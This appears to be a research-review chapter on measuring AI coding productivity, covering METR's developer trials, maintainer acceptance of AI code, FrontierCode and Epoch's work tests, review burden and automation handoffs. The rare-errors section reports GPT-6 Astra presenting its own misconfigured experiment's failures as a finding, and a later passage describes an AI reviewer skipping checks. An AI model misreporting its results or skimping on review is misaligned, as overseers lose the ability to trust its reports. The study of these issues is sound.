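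The fifth cause, unreliable output, took up more developer time because these projects have high standards. A change has to solve the problem without breaking anything else, follow the project's conventions, and include tests and documentation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents working alone on tasks from two such projects often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood. Becker guesses that an AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its suggestions without much checking, but the trial did not measure this.

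He also points out that the parts of a job depend on each other. Suppose AI can do the first part faster than a person but can't do the second, which requires knowing how the first was done. Whoever delegates the first part must then study the result before continuing, so doing both by hand may be quicker. The worked example leaves out this study time because it treats each task as separate.

### Had the developers had enough practice?

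The most common objection was that the developers didn't know the tools well enough. Most had used chatbots for tens or hundreds of hours, but 56% had never used Cursor. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, initially thought the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve was. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* also treats inexperience as by far the strongest counterargument, and calls for repeating the trial with people who have used such tools full time for several weeks.

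Becker and colleagues found little evidence of learning. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer told them that he had had more than 100 hours, and he had been slower with AI. Including him moves the estimate for developers with more than 50 hours from a 25% speedup to about zero.

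Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, also replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why this result was different. He said the expert forecasters also knew how little some developers had used Cursor and still expected large gains. He added that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. But he accepted that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test.

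Denicola had hardly used coding agents before, but he too doubts that this was a major reason, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. Quentin Anthony, another participant, had the best result, a 38% speedup. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) describes his habits, which include choosing different models for different jobs, starting new chats often and limiting how long he spends with a model. Knowing when to stop using AI may therefore matter more than knowing how to operate the editor. One participant's success doesn't prove this, especially since three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

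### Was the sample too small, or the setting too unusual?

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is a slowdown of only 2%. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that also allows for chance in which developers took part, so AI may have had no effect on average. But the result would still contradict the forecasts, because even the lower end of the reported interval is far from a 24% saving. METR also found a similar slowdown when it used other statistical methods, and when it used the length of the recordings instead of the times developers reported.

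Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job?*, is impatient with these robustness checks and would have preferred a simple table of the raw times. He considers METR's analysis about as good as typical quantitative social science, but he accepts the broader conclusion that people are far too optimistic about how much faster AI tools make them.

Some critics suspected that hourly pay had encouraged developers to slack off. Developers earned the same rate with and without AI, so this could explain the difference only if AI made slacking off easier. The extra idle time is consistent with that. Becker saw nothing in the recordings that convinced him that this had happened, and Denicola says that being recorded kept him focused. METR had decided against paying per task because developers might then have split up their work or lowered their standards.

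The slowdown is unlikely to be the result of developers doing more with AI than the task required, because those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others. Developers did write 47% more code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and more code isn't necessarily better.

The setting was unusual, as METR acknowledges. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a complex task set by the researchers. In another experiment, programmers who built a very simple web server were 56% faster with AI. These results can all be true, because people in the other experiments were not working on code they had maintained for years. The METR result is weak evidence about beginners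 or new projects.

The trial may be more relevant to AI companies. Becker argues that the code a company uses to serve its models to customers may resemble a mature open-source project more than a researcher's throwaway script does. If AI speeds up work on the scripts but not on the mature code, the time spent on the mature code limits the company's overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

### What the trial cannot show about later models

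The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues wrote that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. At a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what the best systems had reached by late 2026, the formula gives these maintainers a speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 0.82 to 0.88. This assumes that instructions and checking take as long as in the worked example and that maintainers are still 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. The trial cannot confirm either assumption for later models.

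Developers also work differently now. In the trial, Denicola worked on one task at a time and watched the agent closely. He wrote afterwards that he would prepare detailed instructions and run all nine of his AI tasks in parallel, so that an agent stuck for half an hour would barely delay him. By early 2026 many developers were working this way, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but considers the data unreliable and likely to understate the speedup.

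## Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

In August 2025, METR reported on an AI agent that worked alone on 18 tasks from METR's developer trial. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of attempts. METR's researchers also read a sample of the code and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of it, meaning accept it into the project, without substantial further work.

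When AI-written code passes its tests but is not ready to use, whoever delegated the task has to find and fix the remaining problems. A time horizon based on automatic tests does not include that work.

### What the tests missed

Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR chose tasks for which the maintainers had also written tests, and it hid those tests from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR then read 15 submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and looked for five kinds of problem.

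| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. Submissions that passed the tests usually did what the task required, but they had the other problems about as often as the ones that failed. The sample is very small, and even the 38% pass rate could be off by 19 percentage points in either direction.

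METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair the average submission. Submissions that passed the tests still needed 26 minutes, a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole task. Both figures are rough guesses based on comparing the agent's code with the maintainer's.

Repairs of that length greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose a maintainer spends 12 minutes on instructions and a fifth of the task's length on checking, as in the worked example. If the agent's code were always ready to use, a 78-minute task would take her about 28 minutes, a speedup of 2.8. If the code always passed the tests but needed 26 minutes of repair, the task would take 54 minutes, a speedup of 1.5. With the average repair time of 42 minutes, the speedup is only 1.1.

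METR points out that an agent may do better on projects where documentation and test coverage matter less. METR also used a simple agent and gave it no feedback. Telling the agent that it had left out the documentation might have fixed many of the problems.

### What maintainers accept

METR's own staff made those judgments, and they looked at only one model. In March, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with five models and four maintainers, who decide what code goes into their projects. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

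The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier and accepted only 68% of them, so whether code is ready to merge depends partly on who reviews it. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

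Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR also told them to ignore missing tests, a problem that all four passing submissions in the August study had.

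METR also calculated each model's 50% horizon twice, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's horizon fell from 39 minutes to 2, which moved it from slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 to behind it. The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The maintainers' general strictness may also explain part of the drop, since they rejected nearly a third of the human work too.

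A gap like this does not necessarily change how fast horizons grow. If the maintainers' horizon always stayed at a sixth of the test-based one, it would reach any given length about nine months later, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months. But the delay will grow if acceptance by maintainers improves more slowly than test results. METR found some sign of this, as the acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The difference shrank when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

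METR does not interpret the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again. Better instructions might also prevent many of the rejections. But someone has to write those instructions and objections, which also takes human time.

### Why automatic scoring hides the cost

METR also uses automatic scoring for its main suite, so neither the AI's success rate nor the human times reflect the cleanup and documentation a project might require, or the time a colleague would spend reviewing the code.

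A benchmark also comes with a scoring program. In the August study, METR could score the agent's code automatically only because the maintainers had already done the task and written tests as part of their solutions. Someone who delegates new work doesn't have those tests. They can write some themselves, ask an AI to write some and decide whether to trust the result, or read the code.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at AI code that had failed the tests, they found valid solutions for only 1 of 27 issues.

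### Current models on FrontierCode

All the models in METR's two studies are now at least a year old. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has since built a benchmark to assess whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the original version in June. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter grading.

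More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, basing each task on a project they maintain and spending over 40 hours on it. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that misses one scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, so they do not mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the newer model's work.

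The larger tasks and stricter grading lowered some models' scores much more than others'. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5%, a difference of 7 points. On the new version, Gemini scored 26.3%, 19 points behind Opus.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers unstated requirements that a careful programmer could infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, a user reports a bug in one part of a program, and the same bug exists in a similar part that the user didn't mention. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has followed its instructions but left the bug in the other part.

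Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features to leave out and the version to match. It also specifies that the new code must treat the number 1 and the logical value "true" as equal, as Python does. This detail leaves the agent little to guess. At work, a person would have to think of those details and write them down, which might use up the time saved on checking.

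FrontierCode's results come from Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't fully assess them. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's benchmark directory, rates the previous version "Not enough info". But the low scores are consistent with METR's findings, and Cognition has little reason to make coding agents look worse than they are.

### Current models on Epoch's own work

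In October, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean 65% of the work is automated. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For instance, they were good at proposing research directions but poor at turning them into experiments that someone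 could run.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The tasks are few and come from one organisation, whose staff set the standard for their own jobs. The models also get only one attempt, which makes the test harder than ordinary delegation, where people give feedback. Even so, the results come from some of the most capable models available, months after task horizons passed the length of a working day.

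A model can do most of a job well and still rarely produce finished work. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an AI meets each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, only 35% of its drafts meet all ten. Raising the rate for each requirement to 99% raises the share of finished drafts to 90%. In practice, failures often occur together, which weakens the effect, but a modest improvement in quality can still remove a lot of repair work.

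This may already be happening one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as models reach the required standard.

### What a reviewer has to work out

Before approving a change, a reviewer has to understand what the code should do, whether it does that, and what else in the program depends on it. A programmer who wrote the code by hand already knows much of this, but when an agent wrote it, the reviewer has to work out from the code why it was written that way. A line that looks unnecessary may handle a rare case or be left over from an approach the agent abandoned, and the reviewer often can't tell which without reading the code that uses it.

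Missing work is even harder to spot. In Cognition's example of the repeated bug, the agent's change contains no mistake, but a reviewer has to read code the agent never touched to discover that the second bug is still there. The time this takes depends on the size of both the project and the change.

Large changes can also take disproportionately long to check because their parts may affect one another. Five new components can interact in 10 pairs, and ten can interact in 45. A reviewer can ignore most of these pairs if the components are well separated, but must first confirm that they are.

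METR's two studies fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. The human solutions in the March study changed about 17 lines on average, and maintainers would have accepted around half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The tasks in the August study involved more than 500 lines on average, and none of the submissions was acceptable. METR cautions against comparing the studies strictly because they used different models and reviewers.

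### Rare errors

As AI improves, reviewers find fewer errors for the time they spend. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each change. She reads for 1 hour 40 minutes per faulty change if one change in ten has a serious error, and for almost 17 hours if one in a hundred does.

The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to recognise, because tests and the agent's own checks have removed the obvious ones. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it, because models do often fail. Finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

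People also tend to check less closely when a machine is usually right, so a reviewer may miss a rare faulty change.

### How long review takes

The worked example assumed that checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task. In its March study, METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Dividing the first time by the second would give a direct measure of this fraction for code, but METR's write-up reports neither. The review times from the early 2025 trial and OpenAI's GDPval study are less direct measures.

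Review time can cause delays even if each review is short, because other people's changes have to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, if reviewers can handle $\mu$ changes a day and receive $\lambda$ at random times, the average time from submission to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and receives seven. A change then takes a third of a working day, on average, to get through review. If AI helps the programmers submit 9.5 changes a day, or 36% more, the average rises to two working days, six times as long. Above ten a day, the backlog grows until people submit less, spend more of their time on review or read the code less carefully.

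Studies that time individual programmers, such as the early 2025 trial, leave out the time reviewers spend and the wait for review. They can therefore miss it if an AI tool speeds up the author of each change but gives colleagues more to read.

### How much AI reviewers can help

Much of this work can be automated. Three quarters of the passing submissions in METR's August study had formatting or type-checking errors, and ordinary software can find most of these in seconds and fix many of them. An AI reviewer can also detect missing documentation or tests and send the code back before a person reads it.

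AI can also find subtler faults. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had people and AI audit solutions that the projects had already accepted. They often found rare cases that the accepted code handled badly. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differs from the one the project had merged. One AI agent found a security flaw in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. Experienced human reviewers had let that flaw through, so human review is not a perfect standard either.

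These successes do not show how many faults an AI reviewer misses, or how many false alarms people must deal with. Suppose 30% of an agent's changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the good ones. Out of every 100 changes, it flags 31 and approves 69, of which 6 are faulty. If people read only the flagged changes, they read less than a third of the total, and about 9% of the changes they skip are faulty, compared with 30% if there were no reviewer.

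A second AI reviewer with the same accuracy could reduce that 9% to about 2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both missed the same faults, the second would catch none of the remaining errors and only add false alarms. This is a real risk when the same model, or a similar one, writes and reviews the code. An AI reviewer can also skip checking, as one mostly did in Lijo's experiment with financial briefs when its prompt described errors as rare.

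AI reviewers may also help models write better code in the first place. METR suggested in its August study that if AI judges can reliably score documentation and code quality, developers could use those scores as rewards in training. Models could then improve at this kind of work as they have at passing tests. Models showed signs of progress even without that. In the March study, the gains from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly in code quality.

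METR also says the standards themselves may change. Projects require clear, well-documented code largely because people have to read and change it later. If agents do most of that work, some of those requirements may matter less, although METR thinks large projects will probably still need them.

### Work that is cheap to check

Checking work takes far less effort than doing it when a reliable standard for the answer already exists. For the NetworkX task, a program can compare the old and new versions on thousands of networks and time both, though rare inputs could still cause problems.

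A person can also check some work quickly. It takes seconds to see whether a simple chart has the right labels and is easy to read, which may be part of the reason Epoch could start automating its charts early, though the data behind a chart take longer to verify. When an agent claims to have found a security flaw, a working attack proves it within minutes, but there is no similarly quick way to prove that a program has no flaws.

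Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee of correctness. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical argument, however long, so a mathematician only has to check that the theorem and its definitions match what she intended. Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a precise specification.

A human still needs to check the specification itself. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but a request to make a company's website easier to use has no comparably short specification, and someone will probably have to try the new site to find out whether the agent succeeded.

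## Measuring speedup once developers no longer want to work without AI

To measure how much AI speeds people up, researchers need to know how long the same work takes without it. In early 2025, METR found experienced open-source developers willing to do about half their tasks without AI, and they were slower with it. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but by then many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude that the new data are unreliable for estimating how much AI now speeds developers up.

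METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. One uses records of people's sessions with coding agents to estimate how much time the agents saved. Another compares people using a newer model with people using an older one.

### The second developer experiment

Ten of the 16 developers from the first trial took part again, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

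| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Returning, late 2025 (10 people) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| New, late 2025 (47 people) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. The difference between the returning and new developers could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is surprising, because the first trial suggested AI would help more on smaller and less mature projects.

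Going from 0.84 to 1.22 is a 45% improvement, though the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back. Time horizons grew much more. GPT-5, released the month the second experiment began, had a horizon 2.3 times as long as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers used in the first trial. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon 4.9 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

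According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. Becker and colleagues think, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably helps more than it did in early 2025, but they call the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

The experiment paid developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, but a growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse to take part, so those who do take part probably benefit less from it than the average developer. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI.

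Among developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 12 minutes on each of seven tasks and cuts each of the other three to 24 minutes. If she submits only the first seven, the measured speedup is 1.05, while her speedup across all ten is 1.44. Random assignment can't correct this, because only the submitted tasks are randomized.

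Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the tasks they do finish will make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR had also cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50. Interviews and surveys led it to attribute most of the selection to developers' higher expectations of AI, but it thinks the lower pay probably contributed. The pay difference makes the two experiments harder to compare.

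Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 20 minutes of her time, but she will report an hour unless she stops and restarts her timer whenever she switches tasks.

METR judged the unfinished tasks and timing errors less serious than the missing developers and withheld tasks. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers said that having AI available changed the quality of their code or how much testing and documentation they did, which a difference in time doesn't capture.

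### How much could the missing work change the result?

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound, but that depends on developers being right about where AI helps. Developers in the first trial thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down. Those who refuse to work without AI may also be overestimating how much it helps them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how AI's effect on task time varied. Across all developers, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

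The developer who gained most took an estimated 25% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.33. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases observed. Combining them with the observed results gave a time reduction of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25.

TFD deliberately chose values that favoured AI and does not offer 1.25 as a best guess. The actual speedup could still be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. The developer who avoided tasks that take two hours with AI and 20 without was describing a tenfold speedup, far outside the range TFD used.

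METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, the heaviest AI users are the most likely to be missing. They may resemble employees of AI companies more than the remaining participants do, so the experiment provides especially little evidence about the people who matter most for forecasts of takeoff.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

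People who use coding agents leave a record of what they asked for and what the agent did. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR used such records to make the estimates mentioned in the worked example, in which AI reduced the human time needed by factors of about 1.5 to 13 for seven METR staff.

To estimate the time staff spent with AI, Deng divided each day into ten-minute periods and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A period counted once even if the person was using several agents. Deng then had GPT-5 read shortened transcripts and estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project but didn't use AI. Deng told it to exclude rejected work and time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs they had introduced.

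Deng compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human ones. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and most were longer. When METR asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, all their answers were below the calculated ratios. She thinks the method can distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving or a hundredfold one, but cannot give a precise figure.

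The method can also miss the time people spend checking an agent's work. If someone reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing a message, that half hour counts as zero. The method can overcount too, since a single short message counts as ten minutes of work.

The highest ratio for a single session was 196. A staff member sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which GPT-5 estimated would have taken 785 minutes by hand. The ratio implies the staff member spent four minutes on the task. Reading 23 evaluations carefully would take much longer, and without AI he might not have evaluated all the tools.

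These ratios also apply only to work done with Claude Code. The person with the lowest average, 2.1, used it for about 1.3 hours on the days they used it. If the rest of an eight-hour day went no faster, the speedup for the whole day would be 1.17. The person with the highest average, 11.6, used it for more than 11 hours a day, so counting other work would reduce their ratio much less.

He also organised his work around running agents in parallel. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours while he started others. Staff who ran more agents at once generally had higher ratios, though running more agents may not have caused the savings. Deng argues that experiments should let people work on several tasks at once, because doing them one at a time may understate what AI can do.

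Deng regards the ratios as soft upper bounds. Transcripts contain only work that people chose to do with AI, so they tend to overstate AI's benefit. METR's experiment missed some of that work and probably understated the benefit. The two results aren't upper and lower bounds on the same speedup, though, because they come from different people doing different work.

Epoch AI has used language models to estimate how much human effort the code in OpenAI's Codex repository would have taken without AI, and it treats the implied saving as an upper bound. Surveys are simpler, but they rely on people's own estimates. In one survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported threefold increase in speed.

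### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model).

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

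This design avoids the main problems of the second developer experiment. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. Because everyone does the same task, differences in speed can't come from one group choosing work that suits AI.

But the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as AI did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI.

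The ratio also depends on which result the researchers use as the target. Improvements to a program often get harder to find as work goes on. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in five hours, and need another three hours to reach 20. If people with the newer model reach 20 minutes in five hours, their speedup is 1.6, although their script takes only 9% less time to run than the other group's did after five hours. With a more demanding target, the ratio could be much larger, since people with the older model might take days to reach it or never do so.

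Active human time also leaves out time when only the computer is working. If Fable 5 ran more experiments between messages, its users could need less active time without finishing sooner. This matters for a research programme, where experiments compete for a limited supply of chips.

### How the speedup compares with the growth in time horizons

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Fable 5's horizon can be roughly estimated from METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model of the same generation. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with progress continuing roughly on trend.

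Opus 4.6 had come out four months earlier. If horizons double every 3.6 to 7 months, they grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in that time, which would put Mythos 5's horizon at about 18 to 26 hours. If Fable 5's horizon is similar, the speedup of 1.8 is about as large as the growth in the horizon.

That gain is much larger than the worked example predicts. In that example, raising the horizon from 12 hours to 26 makes a person only about 18% faster on a two-hour task, and only about 28% faster even on a 20-hour task with a fixed checking time of 0.3 hours. The pilot is therefore evidence that better AI can sometimes make people much faster even when they already use a capable model.

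The type of task may explain the difference, because a computer can check a script's running time automatically. The worked example also counts each attempt as either a success or a failure, whereas a better model can help someone improve a script step by step.

The comparison is very rough, because it assumes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are similar and estimates their horizons from a trend. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 adds to the uncertainty, though some errors would affect both models and partly cancel out. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If this correction raised both models' horizons by similar percentages, the ratio would barely change.

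### How little one task can prove

Testing more people on the same task makes the result for that task more precise, but it doesn't tell researchers whether other tasks would give a similar result. If an experiment has $k$ tasks and $n$ participants in total, the variance of the estimated average speedup, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{n}$$

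Here $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is how much the true speedup varies between tasks, and $\sigma_{\text{person}}$ reflects differences between participants and other random variation. With only one task, adding participants reduces the second term but not the first.

Suppose the typical speedup from a newer model is 1.4, and one standard deviation between tasks is a factor of 1.5. Even a perfect measurement on one randomly chosen task would fall outside the range from 0.93 to 2.1 about a third of the time. For the average of 16 tasks, the corresponding range would be 1.27 to 1.55. A confidence interval based only on differences between participants would not include this uncertainty.

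The pilot's task is also unusual because it has a single clear goal. When METR gave Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misunderstood nuanced instructions on difficult software tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. People who only have to make one script faster have little need to deal with these weaknesses.

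The pilot also does not reproduce the conditions of the first developer trial, in which people worked on projects they had maintained for years. A larger experiment could include several kinds of task and people who already know the code, though finding enough people with the same expertise would be harder.

### Choosing a different experiment

METR has considered offering higher pay and running shorter, more intensive experiments, which could persuade more people to work without AI for comparison. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. That developer might agree to work without AI for two days but not for several months. But researchers would learn less from a short experiment about how people organise long projects around AI.

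Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to take part, because they might have to do all their work without it. The results would also be less precise, because researchers could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

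The loss of precision could be large. Suppose developers' speeds typically differ from the average by a factor of two, and researchers split 57 developers into two nearly equal groups. Unless the researchers adjust for those differences, they couldn't distinguish a measured speedup below about 1.4 times from no effect. They could improve precision by first timing every developer on similar work.

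A study with fixed tasks can also include a group that works without AI. This would show how much AI helps overall, which comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 doesn't. The study could also have the AI do the tasks alone. If it did as well as people using the same model, their time would be adding nothing to the result, and the speedup from further automation could be much larger than 1.8.

METR also plans to keep studying records of ordinary work. Such records show, for example, that Claude Code writes about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Figures like this measure how widely people use AI, but not how much longer the work would have taken without it.

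Even when nobody will work without AI, researchers may still be able to compare each new model with the previous one. If the task stayed the same, three successive 1.8x speedups would multiply to a 5.8x speedup. But once AI can do a task almost entirely on its own, people spend most of their time on other work, so researchers have to keep choosing new tasks. If AI helps less with those tasks, multiplying the old speedups will overstate how much faster people now work.

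## Drivers who must take back control from partial automation

Some cars can steer and control their speed on a motorway but need the driver to take over at roadworks or when the lane markings disappear. This is partial automation, in which a machine does part of a job and a person remains responsible for the rest or for the machine's failures. A driver who has been looking elsewhere must first work out what is happening. The time this takes and the errors it causes are a handoff cost, which arises whenever work passes between a person and a machine.

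People who delegate to AI agents also spend extra time and effort on handoffs when an agent gets stuck, asks a question or does the wrong thing. Researchers have measured this burden much more thoroughly in driving than in office work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so automation tends to remove the easy parts of a job and can make the hard parts harder. The operator mostly watches but must take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

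By then, an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may be out of practice. They may overshoot a new setting and have to correct, as a beginner does, when they could once reach it smoothly with a few actions. If the readings then swing up and down, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged an adjustment.

Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use, and people acquire it mainly through practice. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. She gives no measurement of how quickly skill fades.

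Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act without that preparation.

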